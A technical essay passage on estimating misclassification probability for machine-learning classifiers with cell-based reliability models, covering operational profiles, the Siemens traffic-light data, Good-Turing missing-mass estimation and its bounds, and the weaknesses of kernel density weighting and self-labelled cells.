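# Unobserved input regions in cell-based reliability assessment of machine-learning classifiers

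## What a cell-based reliability model adds up, and what it leaves out

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as camera images into "red light" and "green light". A machine-learning classifier learns to do this from labelled examples, and its makers cannot tell in advance where it will go wrong. Reliability assessment tries to estimate how often it will be wrong in use. Cell-based reliability models are one type of method for this. The assessor divides the space of possible inputs into small regions, estimates how often the classifier errs in each, and adds up the estimates, giving more weight to regions where inputs fall more often.

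The method never covers every input. Some regions contain no data, some could not be tested within the budget, and inputs occasionally come from conditions the designers did not anticipate. The classifier still produces an output in all of these cases, so the assessor has to assign them a failure rate, either measured or assumed.

### The operational profile and the chance of a wrong answer

A failure rate has meaning only relative to a pattern of use. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, described the operational profile as "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". For a classifier, this is a probability distribution over the inputs it receives in use.

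Changing the profile can greatly change the reliability estimate. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a test in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A weighted average of these scores gives about 87% correct answers for a user whose questions resemble the easier set nine times in ten, and about 59% for a user with the opposite mix. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), the source of that test, found Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 much less sensitive to the mix because it did about equally well on both kinds of question.

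For classifiers the quantity of interest is the probability of misclassification per input, or pmi, written λ. It is the chance that the classifier is wrong on the next random input from the operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, define it as an integral over all possible inputs x:

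λ = ∫ 1{x is misclassified} · Op(x) dx

The first factor is 1 for an input the classifier gets wrong and 0 for one it gets right, and Op(x) is the probability density of x under the operational profile. λ is the share of wrong answers in an endless series of independently drawn inputs. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) arrives at the same quantity for discrete inputs, with a sum in place of the integral. λ is also closely related to the "probability of failure on demand" that engineers have long used for safety software.

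The profile is itself an estimate, which limits the accuracy of anything calculated from it. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) points out that nobody can perfectly characterise the distribution of inputs for something as complex as autonomous driving, so any measured failure rate only approximates the real one. Dong and colleagues assume that their data set follows the operational profile, but concede that this assumption often fails in practice. Developers often balance their training data across classes that may occur in unequal proportions in operation.

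### Cells and the weighted sum

Nobody can work out the integral directly, since that would take the right answer for every conceivable input. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), by Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, replaces it with a finite sum. Dong and colleagues later extended that model to larger image problems and to robots. Both versions divide the input space into cells, small regions that do not overlap and that together cover the whole space. Each cell i has two numbers attached to it. Op_i is the probability that the next input falls in the cell, and λ_i is the cell failure rate, the chance of a misclassification given that it does. (Dong and colleagues call the latter the cell's "unastuteness".) The pmi is then

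λ = Σ Op_i λ_i

A hypothetical input space has three cells, which receive 70%, 20% and 10% of the inputs and have failure rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.2. Multiplying each failure rate by its cell's share of the inputs and adding the results gives 0.0007 + 0.002 + 0.02 = 0.0227. About 88% of that total comes from the cell that receives the fewest inputs.

Testers can generate any number of new inputs inside a cell, but they can check the classifier's answers only if they know the correct label, so each cell has to be small enough that one correct label applies throughout. The model therefore uses cells narrower than the minimum distance observed between examples of different classes in real image data sets.

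Dong and colleagues estimate Op_i with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump of probability on every collected data point and adds the bumps up. They multiply the height of the resulting surface at the cell's centre by the cell's area to get Op_i. To estimate λ_i, they run the classifier on random points inside the cell and calculate the share of answers that differ from the cell's correct label. This assumes that real inputs are spread evenly over so small a region. They then combine the variances of all the estimates into an upper confidence bound on λ. The bound assumes that the estimates are independent, which they call hard to justify in practice.

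A draft ISO/IEC standard (2025) on statistical methods for neural networks also includes this general approach. The assessor splits up the input space, estimates the probability that a network violates a robustness requirement, and compares the estimate with a critical probability fixed beforehand.

### The Siemens traffic-light data

Both papers test the model on a deliberately simple problem from the AI Dependability Assessment challenge, a student competition that Siemens ran in 2021. The data set has two input variables, each between 0 and 1, so every data point lies in a unit square. Each point is labelled red or green. The challenge is a game between two players, an assessor and a safety expert. The assessor secretly picks a region of the square to be red and a probability distribution over the square, then draws labelled points from that distribution. The safety expert must supply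 a classifier and an upper bound on the probability that it misclassifies the next point. Labelling a red point green may cause an accident, while labelling a green point red wastes time or money.

Siemens remarked that a target error rate of 10⁻³ (one wrong answer in a thousand inputs) or lower could be enough for safety-related applications, but that safety-critical ones would need much lower rates. The problem was two-dimensional because anyone who cannot bound the error in two dimensions has little hope of doing so for real camera images.

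The smallest distance between a red and a green point in this data set is 0.004013. Zhao and colleagues therefore chose cells with a side of 0.004, which gives a grid of 250 × 250, or 62,500 cells. Two points in the same cell are always closer together than any red and green pair in the data.

In the results Dong and colleagues report, the classifier's error on ordinary test data was 0.018. The unweighted average of the cell failure rates was about 0.0030. The weighted sum was higher, at about 0.0049, because the errors cluster near the border between the colours, in the middle of the square, where the inputs are also densest. This makes λ nearly five times the 10⁻³ target, counting both kinds of mistake.

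The 97.5% upper bound on that figure is 0.004899, against an estimate of 0.004891. I would be wary of so narrow a gap.

The bound accounts only for sampling noise and assumes that every cell has the right label, including cells where no data point confirmed one. The printed numbers fit the paper's formula only if 0.000004, which the paper gives as the variance, is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the formula gives a bound of about 0.0088.

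### Normal, empty and cross-boundary cells

The two papers sort cells into three types because of the label problem. A normal cell contains collected data points that all have the same label, which becomes the correct answer for the whole cell. An empty cell contains no collected data points, so the data don't show what the correct answer is, and Dong and colleagues instead use a majority vote among the classifier's own predictions there. "Unobserved cell" is a clearer name, since the cell can still receive inputs later. A cross-boundary cell contains data points with different labels, so no single answer is correct throughout, and Dong and colleagues set its failure rate to 1.

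They expect cross-boundary cells to be very rare if the minimum distance between the classes is estimated well. On the Siemens grid, no cell can contain both red and green points at first, because the cell size comes from the same data. The border between red and green still runs through some cells, even if no data point shows which ones. As more data come in, the smallest distance between a red and a green point can shrink but not grow. Dong and colleagues advise assessors to keep monitoring this distance and to redraw the grid when it changes significantly. Redrawing makes the cells smaller, so the same amount of data leaves more of them empty.

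### Where probability is left over

A cell counts as evaluated when somebody has estimated its failure rate by sampling, or bounded it by formal verification, against a known correct label. Probability escapes that treatment, wholly or in part, in six ways:

- Unobserved cells that are plausible in use. No input has landed there yet, but one could. The total operational probability of all unobserved cells is the missing mass. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) calls the same thing the unseen mass, in its case for the situations a deployed system may meet.
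- Unobserved cells that will never occur. In image problems these are the great majority, since most combinations of pixels do not depict anything.
- Observed cells left untested for lack of budget. Here the data supply a label, but nobody has checked how the classifier behaves around it.
- Parts of a cell that a verifier could not settle. Formal verification proves mathematically that a classifier gives the right answer throughout a region, and the region it can handle is usually smaller than a cell.
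- Cross-boundary cells, where there is no single correct label to test against.
- Inputs from outside the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, give the example of a stop-sign recogniser built for German streets in a car that crosses into France.

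Cells that will never occur are harmless in principle, because their true probability is zero and any failure rate multiplied by it is also zero. The number of empty cells is therefore of little use to an assessor. Zhao makes a similar point about software faults, citing an old study of IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in some 5,000 years. Removing a hundred of those faults helps less than removing one that causes a failure every five years. But nobody has a list of the cells that will never occur. Dong and colleagues do not try to separate them from the plausible ones, and their density estimate gives some weight to both. On the Siemens data, the width setting of each bump is 0.2, or fifty cell widths, so a data point adds probability to cells far away from it.

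If a proof covers 90% of a cell and inputs are spread evenly over the cell, the cautious failure rate is 0.1, the share the proof does not cover. Dong and colleagues instead set the rate to the share the proof does cover. That looks like a mistake, because it would assign a cell a higher failure rate the more of it had been verified.

Lack of budget is a minor nuisance in two dimensions and the normal state of affairs beyond them. With 250 divisions along each axis, a space of eight dimensions has about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ cells. For images, Dong and colleagues accordingly give up on covering the grid. They draw k regions at random from a pool of n regions, one around each collected data point, evaluate those k, and compute

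λ ≈ Σ w_i λ_i / Σ w_i

where w_i is the estimated operational probability of region i. The random draw allows the tested regions to stand in for the untested ones in the pool. It does nothing for unobserved cells, because every region in the pool has a data point at its centre. Dividing by Σ w_i makes the weights of the tested regions add up to 1, and so hands them the probability of the unobserved cells as well. Anyone who reads the result as the pmi of the whole system has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the classifier fails exactly as often where there are no data as where there are some.

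### Counting each input once

Some of these categories overlap, so adding them up gives too large a total. For example, a week of use might produce a thousand inputs, with 50 from outside the ODD and 100 in cells without any collected data point. If 40 inputs belong to both groups, the total is 110 rather than 150. A foreign stop sign in a snowstorm would be counted twice because it is outside the ODD and also unlike anything in the data.

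Removing the fifty out-of-domain cards first avoids the mistake. Of the 950 that remain, sixty lie in unobserved cells, so the missing mass within the ODD is 60/950, or about 6.3%. The other 890 lie in cells with data.

The same double counting can happen inside a cell. If an assessor has already raised a cell's failure rate to 0.1 because a proof left a tenth of the cell unverified, including that tenth in a separate total of unverified probability counts it twice. Zhao gives a related warning about small input variations, such as slight changes in pixels or wording. If the operational profile and the sampling already capture these variations, the estimate includes them, and adding them as a further risk counts them again.

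### The account and the running example

Sorting in that order leads to a formula with a place for each part of the leftover:

λ = qλ_q + (1 − q)[uλ_u + (1 − u)λ_s]

Here q is the out-of-domain share, the fraction of inputs in use that come from outside the ODD, and λ_q is the failure rate assumed for them. Within the ODD, u is the missing mass, λ_u is the failure rate assumed for unobserved cells, and λ_s is the failure rate over the evaluated cells. The split between inside and outside the ODD follows Kläs and colleagues, who apply it to the probability of a safety-related failure and also call the ODD the "target application scope". The bracket is the weighted sum over cells for in-domain inputs, grouped into unobserved and evaluated cells. Each group's rate is the average of its cells' failure rates, weighted by how often inputs reach them.

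The assessor includes a partly verified cell in λ_s at its cautious rate. Observed but unevaluated cells, and cross-boundary cells, need a third term in the bracket, equal to their share of the in-domain probability times the rate the assessor assumes for them. This term is zero when the assessor has evaluated every observed cell. The unverified mass consists of the missing mass, the observed but unevaluated cells and the out-of-domain inputs.

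The formula is uncontroversial as probability theory, but people disagree about what to put into it. Assessors can obtain λ_s through sampling and verification, and there are ways to estimate u and q. However, assessors have no test results for the inputs that λ_u and λ_q concern.

In this invented example, an assessor has collected 10,000 independent in-domain inputs for a traffic-light classifier and evaluated every cell that contains at least one of them.

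| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Independent in-domain inputs | 10,000 |
| Cells hit exactly once | 120 |
| Observed cells evaluated | all |
| Failure rate over evaluated cells, λ_s | 0.002 |
| Out-of-domain share, q | 0.003 |
| Target for λ | 10⁻³ |
| Missing mass, u | to be estimated |
| Rates for unobserved cells and out-of-domain inputs, λ_u and λ_q | to be chosen |

The evaluated cells alone fail at twice the target rate, so the hypothetical classifier needs improvement even before the remaining cells are considered. The number of cells hit exactly once, 120, helps estimate how many more cells have yet to receive an input. That number is small for 10,000 inputs. If the same number of inputs fell uniformly at random over the 62,500 cells of the Siemens grid, about 8,500 cells would be hit exactly once, so most of the classifier's inputs must come from a limited set of familiar scenes.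 The count is informative only if the inputs are independent. Consecutive frames from one video would hit the same cells repeatedly and make the data look more complete than they are.

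## Estimating how much probability lies in unobserved cells

An estimate of the missing mass must come from data that contain nothing from the unobserved cells. Zoologists have the same problem with species they have not yet caught, and cryptologists with cipher keys they have not yet intercepted. The standard solution, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, relies on the items observed exactly once.

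### Good–Turing estimation

Imagine taking one of the 10,000 inputs in the running example out of the data set and treating it as a new arrival. It lands in an unobserved cell only if none of the other 9,999 inputs shares its cell. That is true of 120 inputs, one for each cell hit exactly once. With f₁ for the number of such cells and n for the number of inputs, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is

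u ≈ f₁/n = 120/10,000 = 0.012

The same result follows from expectations. Let p_j be the probability that an input falls in cell j. After n independent inputs, cell j is still empty with probability (1 − p_j)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is

E[u] = Σ p_j (1 − p_j)ⁿ

Now suppose one more input arrives. The chance that exactly one of the n + 1 inputs falls in cell j is (n + 1) p_j (1 − p_j)ⁿ, because any of them could be the one that does. Summing over all cells gives the expected number of cells hit exactly once, which is n + 1 times the earlier sum. The expected missing mass after n inputs therefore equals the expected number of cells hit exactly once after n + 1 inputs, divided by n + 1. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2017) traces the estimator back to this identity.

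Computed from n inputs, f₁/n estimates the missing mass after n − 1 inputs. It is therefore slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n, or 0.0001 in the running example.

The estimator needs no labels and no list of possible cells. Cells that will never occur have p_j = 0 and add nothing to either sum, so the assessor does not have to separate them from the plausible ones.

The estimate requires independent inputs from the operational profile, and common ways of preparing data violate this requirement. Balancing the classes changes the profile, so the estimate then describes the balanced data. Deleting near-duplicate images may leave only one input in a cell that had five, which inflates f₁. Consecutive video frames lower f₁ because they hit a rare cell several times instead of once.

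### How far off the estimate can be

Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, worked out the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate. Leaving out terms that vanish faster than 1/n, it is

(1/n) · E[2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)]

where f₂ is the number of cells hit exactly twice. If the running example has 40 such cells, the formula gives a typical error of about 0.0014, or 12% of the estimate.

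Some distributions produce much larger errors. Rajaraman and colleagues show that the mean squared error can reach about 0.61/n but not more than 0.618/n, up to smaller terms. For 10,000 inputs, this means a typical error of up to 0.0079. Spreading probability evenly over about 1.17 times as many cells as there are inputs comes close to this worst case. A better estimator could not reduce the worst-case error very much, since every estimator has some distribution for which its mean squared error is at least about 0.25/n, a typical error of 0.005 for 10,000 inputs.

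These are averages over many hypothetical data sets. A certification body may instead want an upper bound that holds with 95% confidence whatever the distribution. McAllester and Schapire proved such a bound in 2000. As Rajaraman and colleagues quote it, the estimate and the true missing mass differ, with probability greater than 1 − δ, by at most

2/n + √(2 ln(3/δ)/n) · (1 + 2 ln(3n/δ))

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.0286 and the bracket about 27.6, so the slack is 0.79. The upper bound on u is then 0.80, which is too loose to be useful.

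A newer inequality from Ben-Hamou and colleagues gives a better bound. For any s > 0, the missing mass exceeds its expected value by more than √(2vs) + s/n with probability at most e⁻ˢ, where v is twice the expected number of cells hit at least twice, divided by n². Because n inputs can hit at most n/2 cells two or more times, v is at most 1/n.

The bound must also allow for noise in f₁. Replacing one input changes f₁ by at most 2, so McDiarmid's inequality limits how far f₁/n is likely to fall below its expected value. If each of the two inequalities may fail with probability 2.5%, the first adds 0.0275 to the bound and McDiarmid's adds 0.0272. The 95% upper bound in the running example is then 0.012 + 0.055 = 0.067, which is more than five times the estimate but could still be useful to an assessor.

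f₁/n overestimates the missing mass on average, but it can fall below it in a given sample. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, nevertheless propose using f₁/n itself as a bound to decide when to release software. They replace inputs with users' encounters with defects, and cells with the defects. The missing mass is then the probability that a user meets a defect that nobody met in testing, and they call f₁/n "a conservative upper bound" on it.

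They tested the idea on simulated software with 20 equally common defects:

| Encounters, n | Average estimate | Average true missing mass | Samples in which the estimate covers the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2928 | 0.2766 | 53% |
| 50 | 0.0809 | 0.0765 | 57% |
| 100 | 0.0063 | 0.0059 | 89% |

At 25 encounters, the supposed bound holds only slightly more than half the time. The last row shows 89% because all 20 defects have already turned up in about 89% of samples of that size, so the true missing mass is zero and any estimate covers it. In the remaining samples, at least one defect, with a probability of 0.05, is still missing. To cover that, the estimate would need at least five defects seen exactly once, and the expected number is about 0.6. At this sample size, the bound therefore almost always fails when a defect is still missing. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call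 the estimate noisy and point readers to inequalities that allow for sampling error. Anyone who uses their method for safety purposes should also apply such an inequality.

### Why no estimator works for every distribution

As the data grow, the absolute error of the Good–Turing estimate shrinks towards zero, but the relative error does not always do so. Mossel and Ohannessian, in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015), proved that no estimator can learn the missing mass to within a given relative error for every distribution. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) contains a similar proof, which holds even when very rare cells carry very little of the probability. *Consistent estimation of the missing mass for feature models* (2019) extends the result to observations that can show several features at once, such as an image that is both dark and blurred.

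For example, suppose half of all inputs fall in one cell, a quarter in a second, an eighth in a third, and so on forever. After 10,000 inputs, the chance that no cell has been hit exactly once is nearly one in five. In that case the estimate is zero, even though the unobserved cells always have some probability. Ten million inputs would not fix this, because the ratio of the estimate to the true value keeps fluctuating as both get smaller.

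Solving this problem requires an assumption about the tail, meaning the very rare cells. Ben-Hamou and colleagues assume regular variation, which means that the number of cells with probability above x grows roughly like x⁻ᵅ as x shrinks, for some α between 0 and 1. If α is above zero, the ratio of the Good–Turing estimate to the true missing mass tends to 1, and the share of observed cells that contain exactly one input is a consistent estimate of α. Word frequencies and species counts often have heavy tails of this sort, and road scenes plausibly do too. But 10,000 inputs provide very little information about cells with probabilities far below 1 in 10,000, so the assumption needs justification from outside the data.

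An error in estimating the missing mass u matters more when u is large, because u enters the sum for λ as an absolute amount. If u is one in a million, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three hardly affects an assessment against a target of 10⁻³. If u is 0.012, the same factor could change the result.

### Counting fresh inputs

A second sample gives a much tighter bound and needs no assumption about the tail. In the running example, the assessor fixes the list of observed cells after the first 10,000 inputs, then collects 5,000 new inputs and counts how many fall outside the listed cells. Each new input has the same unknown probability u of falling outside them, so the count follows a binomial distribution.

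If 60 of the 5,000 fall outside, the estimate is again 0.012. The exact 95% upper bound is about 0.015, the value of u at which a count of 60 or lower would occur only 5% of the time. This bound exceeds the estimate by 0.003, compared with 0.055 for the best bound above.

The binomial bound is consistent with the impossibility theorems. It limits the absolute error, and with 5,000 fresh inputs it cannot fall below about 0.0006, even if none of those inputs lands outside the list.

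Afterwards the assessor can add the fresh inputs to the data set. Some of them occupy new cells, so the missing mass of the combined data is lower than that of the original 10,000 inputs, and the bound still holds. If a second sample is not available, the assessor can split the first, using 5,000 inputs to fix the list and 5,000 to count. The bound is likely to be looser, because 5,000 inputs reach fewer cells than 10,000.

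If an event does not occur in n independent trials, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is about 0.05. Someone might argue that since none of the 10,000 inputs fell in the unobserved cells, the total probability of those cells must be below 0.0003.

This argument is wrong and can greatly underestimate the missing mass. The rule requires the event to be fixed before anyone looks at the data, but the unobserved cells are identified from the data because they contain no inputs. They would be empty even if they held nearly all the probability. If 10,000 inputs fall uniformly at random on the Siemens grid of 62,500 cells, the missing mass is about 0.85, but the rule gives 0.0003.

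The rule works for a region named in advance, such as all scenes with snow at night. It fails if the assessor names a hundred regions, looks at the data, and applies the rule to the combined region of those that are empty.

The binomial bound assumes that inputs are independent, which is its weak point. Suppose the 5,000 fresh inputs come from 50 drives of 100 frames each, and all 60 that fall outside the list come from a single snowy drive. The evidence is then one unfamiliar drive in 50. The exact upper bound on the share of such drives is about 0.09, six times the bound obtained by treating the frames as independent. An assessor with data like this should count drives rather than frames.

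### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Bayesian methods can also give an unseen category some probability. The imprecise Dirichlet model adds a fixed number s of imaginary observations to the data without assigning them to particular categories. For a category with m of the M real observations, the expected probability ranges from m/(s + M), if none of the imaginary observations belong to the category, to (m + s)/(s + M), if all of them do. An unseen category therefore has an expected probability between 0 and s/(s + M).

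Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable*, use the model to allow for uncertainty about the operational profile of systems built from several language models. They divide the inputs into a few broad categories and use a usage log to estimate how often each occurs. In their case study, they declared a profile with shares of 20% and 80% instead of estimating it, so they did not test this part of the method.

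The model is sensible when the categories are few and broad. With s = 2, a common choice, a category such as "fog" that is missing from a log of 50 inputs gets an upper value of 2/52, or about 0.04.

It does badly with thousands of small cells. In the running example, the upper value for all unobserved cells together is 2/10,002, or 0.0002, which is one sixtieth of the Good–Turing estimate. Treating each unobserved cell as a separate category does not help, since they all share the same two imaginary observations.

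The formula ignores f₁, the number of cells hit once, so it gives the same answer whether the 10,000 inputs fall in ten cells or each fall in a different one. The assessor would have to set s to about 121 to get 0.012, and the only reason to choose that value would be f₁. The interval is also a range of expected values, so its upper end is not a confidence bound.

### Spreading probability with kernel density estimation

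The cell-based model in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* assigns probability to unobserved cells through a kernel density estimate, whose Gaussian bumps extend over neighbouring cells whether or not these contain data. The model does not estimate the missing mass, but adding up the weights of all unobserved cells would give an implied value.

Spreading each data point's probability over nearby cells works if those cells have similar probabilities. On the Siemens data, though, the width setting (bandwidth) of 0.2 is fifty times the side of a cell, assuming it is in the same units as the inputs. The bump around each data point then has a peak density of about 3.98, and a cell has an area of 0.000016. A cell with a data point at its centre therefore receives about 0.00006 of that point's probability, and the other 99.99% falls outside the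 cell.

This does little harm when the distribution is smooth, because each cell gains about as much probability from neighbouring points as it loses. The error is large for a system that repeatedly encounters the same scenes. Suppose the 10,000 inputs of the running example occupied 1,000 cells of the Siemens grid. No cell can get a weight above 0.000064, so the observed cells together would get at most 6.4%. The density estimate would therefore place at least 93% of the probability in cells with no data, while the Good–Turing estimate would be 1.2%. When the two differ this much, an assessor should trust the Good–Turing estimate, which relies on counts and does not assume smoothness.

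Some of the probability also falls outside the input space, because a Gaussian bump extends past the edge of the unit square. If the data were spread evenly, the share of a bump's probability between 0 and 1 along one axis would average 1 − 2 × 0.2 × 0.399 = 0.84. For the square it would be 0.84², or 0.71, so about 29% would fall outside.

The loss is smaller for the actual data, which are densest in the middle, because a point at the centre of the square loses only 2.5%, compared with 75% for a point in a corner. The loss also depends on the unit of the bandwidth. Some software multiplies the setting by the standard deviation of the data, which would make the loss for evenly spread data about 9%.

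The published equations do not rescale the cell weights to add up to 1. Without rescaling, the method treats any probability outside the square as free of failures, so its estimate of λ is too low. If the weights add up to 0.71, for example, the true weighted average of the failure rates is 1.4 times the calculated sum. Anyone who reuses the method can check for this by adding up the weights, and correct it by dividing by their total.

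More probability falls outside the unit cube as the number of dimensions grows. With the same bandwidth and evenly spread data in eight dimensions, only about a quarter would stay inside.

### Planning tests to reach rare classes

The methods so far start from a given amount of data. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) of the University of Bremen instead ask how many test images it takes to reach every class, including one that the testers may have overlooked. They developed the approach for freight trains that run without a driver or other staff on board.

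They divide the images that a neural network classifies as obstacles into equivalence classes rather than grid cells. Two images belong to the same class if one can be changed gradually into the other while the network's output stays the same. An obstacle that the network misses lies outside all of these classes. A missing class in their sense is therefore a set of errors, whereas the classifier may well be right in an unobserved cell.

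The number of tests comes from the coupon collector's problem, named after the customer who keeps buying packets until the set of coupons is complete. If class i turns up with probability p_i, the expected number of images needed to see every class at least once is

E(X) = ∫₀^∞ (1 − Π(1 − e^(−p_i x))) dx

For 100 equally likely classes, the expected number of images needed to see every class at least once is about 519. Gleirscher and colleagues then add a hypothetical overlooked class with probability p_u and scale down the other probabilities so that the total remains 1. With p_u = 0.001, the expected number rises to about 1,119.

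An average is not enough for a safety argument, so they use repeated test runs to find how many images are needed to cover every class with a chosen high probability. They conclude, with the corresponding confidence, that the original list of classes is complete if the extended tests find no class outside it.

That conclusion is stronger than the tests can support. They can rule out a single overlooked class with a probability of p_u or more, but many smaller ones could remain, with a total probability much larger than p_u. For example, 120 overlooked classes with a probability of 0.0001 each add up to 0.012. A test with 2,995 images has a 95% chance of finding one class of probability 0.001, but it would be expected to miss about 89 of those 120. It would probably find some of the others, which should warn the testers. The number of new classes found would still not be enough to estimate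 how much probability remained without a method such as Good–Turing.

Gleirscher and colleagues present the method as an alternative to plain random testing, which needs a huge number of samples when errors are very rare. They cite an estimate of about 10¹³ samples for a misclassification probability of 10⁻¹². Sorting images into classes does not avoid this problem for rare classes, because seeing a class of probability p at least once, with 95% confidence, takes about 3/p images however the testers define the classes.

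*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), a longer technical report from the same group, develops the test further and adds an upper confidence limit to the estimated error probability. They argue that the classes must follow the network's internal structure for the tests to cover it comprehensively. However, retraining changes the classes, so the assessor has to work them out again for each new version.

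### The effect of cell size

All these figures depend on how finely the assessor divides the input space. Splitting every cell into smaller ones can raise the missing mass but never lower it, because an empty cell has only empty parts, and an occupied cell may have some empty parts too. The number of cells containing exactly one input also cannot fall, because an input that was alone in its cell will be alone in the smaller one.

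The effect is easiest to see with 10,000 inputs spread evenly over the unit square:

| Cell side | Number of cells | Expected cells hit once | Expected missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2,500 | 183 | 0.018 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 3,679 | 0.37 |
| 0.004 | 62,500 | 8,521 | 0.85 |
| 0.002 | 250,000 | 9,608 | 0.96 |

The inputs are the same in every row. Real inputs are less evenly spread, so the missing mass still rises, but more slowly. Suppose the running example has a two-dimensional input space, and 40 of its cells hold exactly two inputs. If the assessor halves the side of every cell, each cell becomes four. Two inputs placed at random within a cell end up in different quarters with probability 3/4, so about 30 of the 40 pairs separate, which adds about 60 cells hit once. The estimate rises from 0.012 to about 0.018, and cells that held three or more inputs may raise it further. In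 eight dimensions, nearly all the pairs would separate.

Biplab Pal and colleagues observed the same effect in real data in *Blind-Spot Mass*. They define the blind-spot mass as the total probability of all states seen fewer than τ times, where a state corresponds to a cell. With τ = 1 this is the missing mass. One of their data sets is PAMAP2, a public collection of recordings from wearable motion sensors. They used 1,533 five-second windows from two of its subjects, covering 14 activities such as walking. Adding the sensor's tilt to the description of a state raised the number of distinct states from 14 to 44, and adding movement intensity raised it to 78. The blind-spot mass rose with each refinement.

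They estimate that states with fewer than five observations hold about 95% of the probability. They obtained this figure from a separate in-house data set of sensor recordings, using a division even finer than the 78 states, and again from 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. The value was 0.949 both times, and they take the match as evidence of a general property of machine-learning systems.

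The calculation does not support such a broad claim. Although Pal and colleagues present the Good–Turing formula, they computed their results by setting the probability of each state equal to its share of the sample. A state that never appeared then has a probability of zero, so the blind-spot mass for τ = 1 is zero for any data set. The 95% is the share of collected observations that belong to states seen one to four times. In the hospital data, this is 261 of the 275 admissions, and the remaining 14 allow at most two diagnosis codes to have appeared five or more times. Such a result is expected from a small sample and a long list of codes. Since the researchers chose how finely to divide the sensor data, the agreement to three decimal places is very likely a coincidence.

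The PAMAP2 windows are not independent, either. A new one starts every 2.5 seconds, so each shares half its recording with the next. Someone who climbs the stairs once, for twenty seconds, produces several windows, possibly in the same state. The Good–Turing formula would underestimate the unobserved probability from such data, because brief and rare events would hardly ever appear as states seen once.

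Pal and colleagues also split a system's overall accuracy into two parts. With B for the blind-spot mass,

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in supported states + B × accuracy in blind states

This is correct and has the same form as the bracket in the formula for λ. They call it a ceiling on accuracy, but it sets no limit until someone chooses a value for accuracy in the blind states, which is a separate problem. With B = 0.95 and perfect accuracy elsewhere, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 5% to 100%, depending on that value.

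The threshold of five observations makes sense when developers have to judge accuracy from the collected data alone. In a cell-based model, the relevant threshold is τ = 1, because one labelled point makes a cell testable by letting testers generate further inputs around it.

Larger cells reduce the missing mass, but each cell needs a single correct label, which is why the Siemens cells are so small. Cells with a side of 0.02 would cut the missing mass for evenly spread inputs from 0.85 to 0.018. However, many cells along the border between red and green would then contain both colours, and testing them against one label would produce wrong failure rates. Because an assessor under pressure might be tempted to use larger cells anyway, anyone who reports a missing mass should give the cell size and the reason for choosing it, and should settle both before counting the cells hit once.

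## Choosing a failure rate for cells without data

After fixing the cells and estimating the missing mass, the assessor still has to choose λ_u, the failure rate in unobserved cells, to compute λ. The most cautious value is 1. Most published methods give a lower value, which always depends on an assumption about untested cells.

### Letting the classifier label its own cells

Since nobody knows the correct label in an unobserved cell, the model in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* uses the classifier's own majority answer there. The estimated failure rate is then

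λ_i ≈ 1 − (share of the most common answer)

Suppose the correct label for a cell is red, and the classifier answers green on 98 of 100 random points. The true failure rate is 0.98, but the vote labels the cell green, so the method counts the two correct red answers as errors and gives the cell a failure rate of 0.02.

With two classes, a cell with a true failure rate of e scores the smaller of e and 1 − e, so no cell can score above 0.5. More sampling does not help. If the true rate were 0.98, sampling 10,000 points would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.017 to 0.023. Zhao warns that errors in the oracle, the procedure for deciding whether an answer is wrong, "can create false precision".

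The method assumes that the classifier is more accurate than random guessing in every cell. This guarantees that a majority vote picks the right label when there are two classes, but not when there are ten. For example, a ten-class classifier that gives the right answer on 20% of a cell's points and the same wrong answer on 70% does better than random guessing, which is right 10% of the time. The vote still picks the wrong label, so the cell gets a failure rate of 0.3 instead of 0.8.

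The assumption that the classifier is better than random in every cell is also stronger than it sounds. Cells are so small that a classifier will often give the same answer throughout a cell. Its accuracy there is then either 0% or 100%, so "better than random" means "right". The assumption therefore rules out cells where the classifier is always wrong, but an assessment should find out whether such cells exist. The paper describes a classifier that answers "dogs" to every input as perfectly robust but unreliable. Self-labelling would give that classifier a failure rate of zero in every unobserved cell.

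Self-labelling detects cells that the classifier's border runs through. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over the Siemens square, the true border between red and green is a vertical line at 0.50, and the classifier puts it at 0.55. The classifier then gets 5% of inputs wrong. If every cell were unobserved, only the column of cells containing the classifier's border could show disagreement. That column is 0.004 wide, so the estimated failure rate could not exceed 0.002. Halving the cell width would halve this limit without changing the classifier.

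The published results fit this explanation. Zhao and colleagues tested the model on the Siemens data and on two synthetic data sets, one sparse and one dense:

| Data set | Error on test data | Estimated λ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse synthetic data | 0.0800 | 0.0083 | 9.7 |
| Siemens | 0.0180 | 0.0049 | 3.7 |
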